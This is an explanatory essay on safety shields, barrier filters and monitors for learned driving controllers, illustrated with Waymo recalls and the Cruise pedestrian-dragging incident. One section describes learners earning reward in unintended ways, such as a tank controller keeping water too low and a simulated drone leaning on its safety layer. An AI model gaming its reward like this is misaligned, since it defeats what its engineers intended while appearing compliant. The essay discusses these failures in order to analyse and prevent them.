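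In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a stopped bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the path.

This happened only because the predicate "I am in the way" was false and the software also gave getting out of the way priority over staying stopped. Waymo's fix reverses that priority, so the same error should no longer make the car move. Ranking the rules correctly can therefore make some wrong predicates harmless. A correct ranking wouldn't have helped in January, when the agent's answer was about the bus's signals themselves.

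Although the cars already had the feature, Waymo says they began to misbehave only after a software release on August 20, 2025, which changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. Engineers therefore have to measure the predicates' errors again whenever they change a detector or a predictor, even if the rule has not changed.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one incident, recorded by the Austin school district, in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

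### How many incidents followed the fix

Waymo said that the update, completed on November 17, 2025, made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The Austin district disagreed, reporting five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on November 24, cites 19 incidents that the district documented. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

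On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved its problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The agency keeps the total confidential, so the public has no official number of incidents since the fix. Opening the query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

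The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year after the update. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and the fix cut the monthly rate from 10 to 5. Six more months of school traffic would then produce 30 incidents, or 60% of the total. A fix that did nothing could also produce the same majority if the cars met fewer buses afterwards.

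Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, as happened on September 22, 2025, in the first incident that Waymo later traced to the fault. The number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered would be a better measure, but calculating it requires Waymo's own driving records.

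### When the world departs from the model

Even with perfect predicates, a guarantee can lapse because the environment does something that the model rules out. In the shields described earlier, the program that computes the shield counts such a departure as a win for the controller. Alshiekh and colleagues define the safe states of the game as

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \;\cup\; \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big) .$$

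Here $Q$ contains the states of the automaton that tracks the rule, and $F$ contains those in which the rule is unbroken. $Q_M$ contains the states of the environment model, and $F_M$ contains those in which the world has behaved as the model predicts. A state therefore counts as safe if the rule is unbroken or the model has already failed. The resulting theorem is that the rule can be broken only after the model has turned out to be wrong.

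Suppose nobody is drawing water from the hot-water tank, and a fault in the water supply lets in 3 liters per second, while the model allows for at most 2. The shield permits the valve to open when the tank holds 93 liters, and the valve then has to stay open for three seconds.

| Seconds after opening | Highest level in the model | Water that has to fit in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 liters | 93 liters |
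| 1 | 95 liters | 96 liters |
| 2 | 97 liters | 99 liters |
| 3 | 99 liters | 102 liters |

The tank holds 100 liters, so it overflows in the third second. The theorem is still true, because it assumes the model is accurate, and the model stopped matching reality two seconds earlier.

Once the level reaches 96 liters, the game is in the "paradise" state, and a shield built exactly to this definition allows every action from then on. Even if the water supply returns to normal a minute later, the shield will let the learner open the valve at 98 liters. Engineers who want any protection after the model has failed once have to add something to the construction, such as a reset or a fallback.

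A faulty sensor can cause the same flood without any visible departure from the model. If the level sensor reads 5 liters too low, a reading of 93 means the tank holds 98. The shield lets the valve open, and the tank can be full one second later. The reading rises to 95 and stays there while the water overflows, and the model allows both the rise and the steady reading.

### Margins and monitors

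Engineers can allow for bounded measurement errors by adding a margin. If the tank's sensor may read up to 5 liters low, the shield can forbid opening the valve above a reading of 88. For the truck approaching a red light at 20 meters per second, the filter had to start braking 52 meters from the line. If the speed reading may be off by 0.5 meters per second and the distance by 1.5 meters, this becomes

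$$\frac{20.5^2}{2 \times 4} + 2.05 + 1.5 \approx 56 \text{ meters}.$$

Braking four meters earlier restricts the learned policy only slightly, but larger errors need larger margins, which shrink the region in which the policy can operate.

Engineers can't add a margin to a yes-or-no predicate. They can instead make the detector more sensitive, so that the car stops for anything that looks somewhat like a school bus with its lights flashing, but this causes false alarms. If a car meets 1,000 other large vehicles for every stopped school bus, and 1% of those vehicles trigger a stop, it will make ten needless stops for each necessary one. Each needless stop on a busy road risks a rear-end collision.

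Monitors can detect that an assumption has failed. Alshiekh and colleagues note that behavior that departs from the model during operation is evidence that the model is wrong, so the "paradise" state can also serve as an alarm. In the tank, the alarm would sound at 96 liters, one second after the valve opened. Closing the valve at once would prevent the flood but break the three-second rule, so the monitor is useful only if engineers have also decided that preventing an overflow matters more than limiting wear on the valve.

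Some alarms come too late. If the monitor detects a slick road only when the truck brakes for a red light, the truck may already be too close to stop. The monitor needs earlier evidence, such as wheels slipping during gentle braking or a temperature near freezing. Acting on that evidence will sometimes slow the truck on a road that has plenty of grip.

Companies also monitor their fleets, which is how Waymo found the September 22 incident. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the fix reached the last car on November 17, eight weeks after the incident. All 12 citations linked to the fault date from those eight weeks, because the cars kept driving. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when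 it has proof that its cars are breaking the rules of the road. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

If Waymo had suspended service, it would have lost part of its business on school mornings and afternoons. The company accepted this kind of loss in another case in 2026, when it restricted freeway driving after problems that included driving near construction zones. The restrictions were meant to last until Waymo could find and address the causes, and it began to lift them on June 25.

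### A second opinion

If two detectors each miss one bus in 1,000, both will miss the same bus only once in a million encounters if their errors are independent, but real errors seldom are. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that blinds both, such as low sun, the two will miss a bus together about once in 10,000 encounters, 100 times as often. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than a second camera, but it costs more and produces its own false alarms.

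A second source also has to be combined with the first in the right way. In Austin, the car's software had stopped the car, and the agent's answer overrode that decision. If the car had needed both its software and the agent to confirm that the bus's signals were off before moving, it might have stayed where it was. But remote staff are mainly used to free cars that have stopped for no good reason, and under this rule an agent could never release a car that had mistaken a parked delivery van for a school bus. A compromise would be to require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, though this would mean longer waits.

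### When the car doesn't know

A detector can report "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no", and engineers can write the rule so that the car treats "unknown" as the dangerous case. If a vehicle ahead might be a school bus, the car waits until it has positive evidence that the signals are off. The drawback is that a dirty camera or an unusual vehicle can hold up traffic on a whole street.

This remedy works only where one of the options is clearly safer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a "potentially untraversable flooded lane" on a faster road. Treating the uncertain lane as flooded would mean stopping, but a car that stops in a fast lane for a harmless puddle may be hit from behind. Engineers would have to compare the two risks, or make the car slow down early enough to find out how deep the water is.

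The remedy also depends on the detector reporting uncertainty when its input is unfamiliar. If a network confidently labels an unfamiliar school bus as a delivery van, it outputs "no", and the cautious rule is not applied.

### Is safety "modulo assumptions" worth proving?

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim defends guarantees of this kind against critics who think proofs are useless in a physical world full of people. Manheim proposes building a car in layers. It would run on an operating-system kernel that engineers have proved free of certain software errors. On top of the kernel, a small proved program would restrict a neural network's driving to what the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules permit. Engineers would establish failure rates for the sensors as they do for other hardware, with redundancy and built-in error detection. The chance that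 the car causes a crash would then be at most the sum of the chances that each assumption fails.

The claim is deliberately limited, like those rules, to crashes that the car causes. Manheim applies the same reasoning to sabotage. If someone removes a stop sign, people don't blame the human driver who fails to stop.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this is the standard method of safety engineering and that it works for known hazards. A manufacturer can test thousands of brakes and estimate how often they fail. Perception is different because the car will encounter things nobody has tested. Dietterich considers the problem solved for random variation in familiar conditions. To be cautious around unfamiliar objects, the car has to detect that they are unfamiliar, which requires a neural network that represents them differently from familiar ones. He believes nobody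 can guarantee this, and concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Predictions have the same weakness, because toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented vehicles can move in ways the car has never encountered.

The school-bus detector shows why this objection matters. If it finds every bus in 3,000 test encounters, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. That confidence applies only to buses and conditions like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a bus with a new type of stop arm, no matter how many tests engineers run with the old type.

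Manheim agreed that Dietterich's conclusion is true in general but held that the narrower goal is still worth pursuing. Proving that code is free of known technical flaws is useful even though it doesn't stop an attacker from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Manheim thinks that insisting on solving the harder problem first would hold back progress on the one engineers can solve.

Another reader objected that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety comes nowhere near describing how to avoid accidents. Even with working sensors, a car that follows it could crash because the road is slippery or because its software has misread the road layout. Manheim replied that ordinary engineering analysis covers slippery roads, but also revised the post to add conditions it had left out, including that no pedestrian jumps out where the car can't avoid them. Those omissions support the critics on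 one point, that even a careful advocate can easily miss an assumption.

Dietterich suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions". He also suggested stating every assumption explicitly and measuring progress by how far engineers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and changed the post's title to match.

Dietterich is right that the sensing term has no proven bound. Whether the proof is still worth the effort depends on how often the learned planner would break the rule when its inputs are correct. Suppose the detector misses one bus in 1,000, and the planner drives past one in 200 of the buses that the detector finds. Without a filter, the fleet illegally passes about 60 buses in every 10,000. A proven filter prevents about 50 of those violations and leaves the 10 caused by missed detections. If the planner ignores only one detected bus in 100,000, the filter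 reduces the total only from 10.1 to 10, and engineers would prevent far more violations by improving the detector.

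## Failures in the requirements left to learning

A driverless truck can obey every guaranteed rule and still fail. It may stop making progress, break a requirement that its engineers never wrote down in full, carry out a "safe" action that injures someone, or earn its reward in a way nobody wanted. The public-road cases below involve Waymo and General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, Cruise. Neither company presented the rules involved as formally proved, so the cases show how such failures arise but don't show how a proven filter would perform.

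### A robot stuck behind a pillar

A barrier filter can halt a robot permanently by removing exactly the part of the command that would have moved it. Suppose a robot's goal is at the point (0, 0), and a round pillar with a radius of 1 meter has its center at (4, 0). The robot can set its velocity directly, and its policy heads straight for the goal, with the command $k(x) = -0.2\,x$ at position $x$. The filter uses

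$$h(x) = \|x - c\|^2 - r^2 ,$$

where $c$ is the pillar's center and $r$ its radius, so $h$ is zero at the pillar's edge and positive outside it.

A robot that starts at (9, 0) drives toward the pillar, slows down and creeps up to (5, 0), directly opposite the goal. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give a formula for the filtered command. For this robot it becomes

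$$v = k - \frac{\eta}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\,\nabla h \;\text{ if } \eta < 0, \qquad v = k \;\text{ otherwise}, \qquad \eta = \nabla h^{\top} k + \alpha h .$$

At (5, 0), the policy commands $k = (-1, 0)$, or 1 meter per second toward the goal. There $h = 0$ and $\nabla h = (2, 0)$, so $\eta = -2$ and

$$v = (-1, 0) + \tfrac{2}{4}\,(2, 0) = (0, 0) .$$

The robot stands still 5 meters from its goal. It breaks no safety rule, and the filter has replaced the policy's output with the closest allowed command.

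A small disturbance frees this particular robot. If it is slightly to one side of (5, 0), part of its command points along the pillar's edge, and the filter does not change that part. Let $\theta$ be the robot's angle around the pillar, measured from the stuck point. At the edge, the angle grows at a rate of $0.8 \sin\theta$. A robot that starts 1 centimeter off the line takes about seven seconds to slide a quarter of the way around, and one that starts 1 millimeter off takes about ten.

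A different policy turns the same point into a trap. Suppose the policy corrects sideways errors ten times as strongly as it moves forward, as it might after training to follow a straight path. Its command is now $(-0.2\,x_1, -2\,x_2)$, and the angle changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \sin\theta\,(0.8 - 1.8\cos\theta) .$$

This is negative for every positive angle below about 64 degrees, so a robot at the edge within that angle of the stuck point, on either side, slides back to it. Nudging the robot no longer helps. With no filter and no pillar, the same policy would reach the goal from anywhere.

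### Tuning the policy and filter together

Chen and colleagues note that a filter can also make a robot circle forever or drift away without limit. Their method adjusts the policy's gains, the barrier gain $\alpha$, and the weights that set how much the filter counts each kind of change to a command. Adjusting these weights can let the filter push the robot sideways instead of only slowing it down. In the example above, the trap disappears once a squared sideways change counts less than half as much as a squared forward change.

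At each training step, a program simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting points. It scores each run by the robot's distance from the goal during the run and at the end, then adjusts the settings to improve the average score. Chen and colleagues prove that if the unfiltered policy can reach the goal at the start of training, it can still do so after every adjustment. Engineers can therefore stop training at any time and have a usable policy.

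They tested the method in three flat simulated worlds:

| World | Resting points before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | Two, one of which attracts the robot | None observed |
| Around one round obstacle | One, which attracts the robot | One that the robot slides away from |
| Among five oval obstacles in a box | Four, three of which attract the robot | Only ones that the robot slides away from |

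After tuning, every simulated robot stayed safe and approached its goal. The one-obstacle world still has a resting point because some starting points lead the robot around the left side of the obstacle and others around the right. If the command depends smoothly on the robot's position, some starting points in between must lead it around neither side.

The robots in these tests could set their velocity directly, and their policies were multiples of their position. Chen and colleagues leave more complicated motion and policies to future work, so engineers can't yet use the method to rule out traps for a neural network driving a truck.

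### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked the company's remote staff to confirm a decision first. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars added to congestion on already overloaded streets while they waited for a reply.

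Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes cars that appeared to stop in intersections and active travel lanes, with some robotaxis blocking others. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Like the robot, this system had a cautious default that kept it from moving, although the cause wasn't geometry. A filter that counts every standstill as safe will accept a stop in the middle of an intersection. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for a stricter definition that sets a minimum standard for that state. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve the label "Level 4", which means the car can handle such situations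 without a driver.

### Closed freeway lanes

A requirement can also be missing, or the system may enforce only part of it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of incidents that preceded the freeway restrictions Waymo lifted in June 2026. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and all those capable of driverless operation had the fix by June 29.

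It did not end the problem, and Waymo filed another recall on November 19. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, then three more on November 9. According to the filing, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had updated the software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

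| Change by Waymo in 2026 | Next reported incidents |
|---|---|
| Better awareness of freeway closures, after the April events | Seven cars on May 18 |
| Recall software, installed June 16 to 29 | Eight incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| Further update on November 6 | Three cars on November 9 |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as of November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the California ban will last until the company corrects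 the problems.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 entry to November 5, the day before the update, but according to the recall filing, three cars entered closed lanes after the update. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the filing is right, the update failed to prevent another incident within three days.

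Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

The July filing gives two possible causes for the May entries: the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Failing to recognize the zone is an error in a predicate, which no ranking of the rules would correct. The wrong priority is a flaw in the requirements. A car might be right to swerve through a line of cones to avoid a ladder that fell off the truck ahead if the closed lane is empty, but it is wrong to do so to avoid slow traffic when people are working behind the cones.

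The public record doesn't show which of these rules Waymo had hard-coded and which it had left to learning. The incidents therefore don't show whether a written rule against entering closed lanes was missing, was ranked too low, or existed but depended on a detector that failed.

### An officer's signal

A system can enforce only the beginning of a requirement, as happened in the other November recall. According to Rivers, Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6.

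A rule that says "stop if an officer is signaling you to stop" depends only on what the car can see at that moment. When a bus passes between the car and the officer, the condition becomes false and the rule lets the car go. Ignoring the time needed to brake, the full requirement in temporal logic is

$$G\big(\text{stop signal} \rightarrow (\text{stopped} \; W \; \text{go signal})\big) ,$$

where $W$ means that the condition on its left must hold until the one on its right becomes true, or forever if it never does. A shield could enforce this by adding a "held by an officer" state that lasts until someone waves the car on. The predicates for the signals would still have to be right.

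The rule can also make the car wait forever if the officer drives away without waving it on. Engineers could let the car leave when the officer has been gone for a minute and traffic is moving normally, but then they have to decide how the car distinguishes an officer who has left from one standing behind a bus.

### When the safe action does harm

Simplex and similar systems depend on a backup action, such as pulling over, that engineers consider safe. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi stopped but wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries, which she survived.

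Cruise commissioned a legal review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the errors Exponent found. The car lost track of the pedestrian, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Together these errors made it pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The legal review contains almost nothing about GM's role, but the basic account of the pullover matches Cruise's recall filing.

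In that filing, which NHTSA quotes, Cruise said its collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, including after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The recalled software ran on 950 vehicles.

A verified backup controller could have made the same mistake. Suppose engineers have proved that the car can always reach the roadside without hitting any obstacle in its model. If the model omits a person under the car, the checker will find a clear path and approve the maneuver. The misclassification mattered because the car chose between two fallback actions, one of which was disastrous if the crash was misclassified.

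Staying put after a collision isn't always safer than pulling over. Suppose that stopping in a traffic lane leads to a serious injury once in every 1,000 cases, because another vehicle hits the car, and that pulling over with someone underneath almost always causes one. Staying put is then safer whenever the chance that someone is underneath is more than 1 in 1,000. The chance is much higher than that when the car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate them, but probably much lower when it has scraped a guardrail on an empty freeway. Engineers have to choose a fallback for when the car can't identify what it hit, since that is when it is most likely to need one.

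Poor disclosure made the consequences for Cruise worse. Cruise says that California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the state said Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24% (Koopman, 2024).

### Earning the reward in the wrong way

A shield blocks only the outcomes its rules forbid, so the learner can still earn a high reward in a way that defeats the engineers' purpose. The shield on the hot-water tank described earlier prevents the tank from overflowing or running dry, and the learner tries to use as little energy as possible. If less water takes less energy to keep hot, the learner may keep the tank at around 5 liters, which breaks no rule but leaves too little water for a bath.

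Experiments under a filter have produced milder versions of this failure. In the lane-keeping test by Yun and colleagues, the vehicle with the learned backup followed its path more closely but held its target speed less accurately. That was a good trade under the reward, which put most of its weight on sideways errors. Yun and colleagues chose those weights and may have been content with the result, but a passenger who wanted a steady speed would not have been.

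Their simulated drone found a less intended solution, commanding a loop through the ceiling and relying on the safety layer to hold it down.

The engineers have to fix this problem by changing the reward or adding a requirement for what is missing. A stronger filter wouldn't help, because the learner's actions already follow the rules. In the tank example, the engineers could require at least 40 liters, provided the tank starts with that much. After the valve closes, the level can fall by up to 3 liters before the valve may open again, so the shield would let it close only at 43 liters or above. This fix is easy because the new requirement is precise and the existing model is enough to prove that it holds. A requirement such as "give passengers a comfortable ride" would leave much more room for loopholes.

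### More rules

An update can bring a rule written for one failure to every car in a fleet within weeks, whereas a lesson that one human driver learns does little for other drivers. But the closed-lane incidents show that a rule can need several corrections. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls over stopped school buses, flooded roads, construction zones, closed lanes and officers' signals.

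Each new rule also prevents fewer incidents as engineers move from common failures to rare ones. Suppose a fleet has ten common kinds of failure that each cause ten incidents a year, and 1,000 rare kinds that each cause one incident every ten years. Ten perfect rules would prevent 100 of the 200 annual incidents. Preventing another 50 would take 500 more rules, most of them for situations the company has seen once or never.

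New rules can also conflict with old ones. Engineers have to check 66 pairs in a set of 12 rules and 1,225 in a set of 50. The school-bus fault came from such a conflict, since Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles. Similarly, a rule to stay stopped for an officer could conflict with one to make way for an ambulance.

Broader rules reduce the need for patches. A rule such as "slow down when you may be in a construction zone", which Waymo added in June, covers many arrangements of cones and signs, but it also makes the car slow down for some cones that have nothing to do with a closure. Engineers can test how much this affects driving in ordinary traffic before they decide how cautious the car should be.

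### Requirements for progress

Engineers can also use the filter to help keep the system moving. A filter can't guarantee that a truck arrives, but it can enforce some rules that prevent common kinds of blockage. For example, "Do not enter an intersection unless there is room beyond it" is a safety property that the truck can satisfy by waiting at the line. This rule would not have given the cars in San Francisco quicker answers, but a version requiring confirmation before entry could have kept them from waiting inside the intersection.

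The robot behind the pillar can get past it by remembering a temporary goal. Suppose a monitor detects that the robot has barely moved for five seconds and sets a temporary goal at (4, 2), above the pillar. From (5, 0), the original policy now commands $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The filter removes the part that points into the pillar, and the robot moves along the edge at 0.4 meters per second. It has to remember the temporary goal until it has passed the pillar, because otherwise it would turn back toward the original one and might get stuck again. The command now depends on the remembered goal as well as the robot's position, so the argument that some resting point must remain doesn't apply.

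A reward for progress helps when no simple rule is available, but too large a reward makes the learned policy operate at the edge of what the rules allow. For example, it might pull into every gap that satisfies the safe-distance rule, including ones that alarm other drivers. Ranking progress below safety prevents it from overriding the guaranteed rules but doesn't protect courtesy or comfort, so engineers have to weigh those against progress separately.

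### Human help

People can resolve situations that no rule covers, as long as too many don't arise at once. Suppose a driverless-car company's remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2. During a blackout, they receive 12. The backlog grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. If the waiting cars block others, which then ask for help too, the delay grows even faster.

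Doubling the staff would prevent this backlog, but they would be busy only 10% of the time on a normal day. The company could instead answer the most urgent requests first, such as those from cars inside intersections. Smith notes that clearing a jam may require moving particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. More staff wouldn't help if the blackout cut off wireless communication, or if the cars rejected the staff's suggestions. Smith raises both as possible explanations for what happened in San Francisco, without evidence for either.

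Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This removes a bottleneck along with a human check. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often the staff's answers had prevented a mistake, which Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't cover. If the staff had approved every request, the company would lose little by dropping them.

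### Testing what the rules leave out

Engineers have to test the learned behavior with the filter on and measure more than collisions. The robot behind the pillar would get a perfect score on a test that recorded only violations. Useful measures include how often a robot stops for no good reason, how long it stays stopped, and how often it asks for help.

Ordinary trips reveal common problems quickly, but rare events need separate tests. To check a fallback, for example, engineers can simulate a second collision just after the first, place a dummy under a stationary car, or make the collision detector report the wrong side. These tests help engineers find out what happens when the fallback starts from a situation its designers hadn't considered.

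Testing vehicles one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem in San Francisco, because the delays appeared only when many cars needed help at once. A single car at a dark signal could cross it or get a quick answer from remote staff. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning for emergencies, and Smith and Matt Wansley have also called for plans that cover overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road. A company could simulate 1,000 cars with a realistic number of remote staff and a third of the traffic lights off to find out how quickly the backlog grows and which cars to move first.
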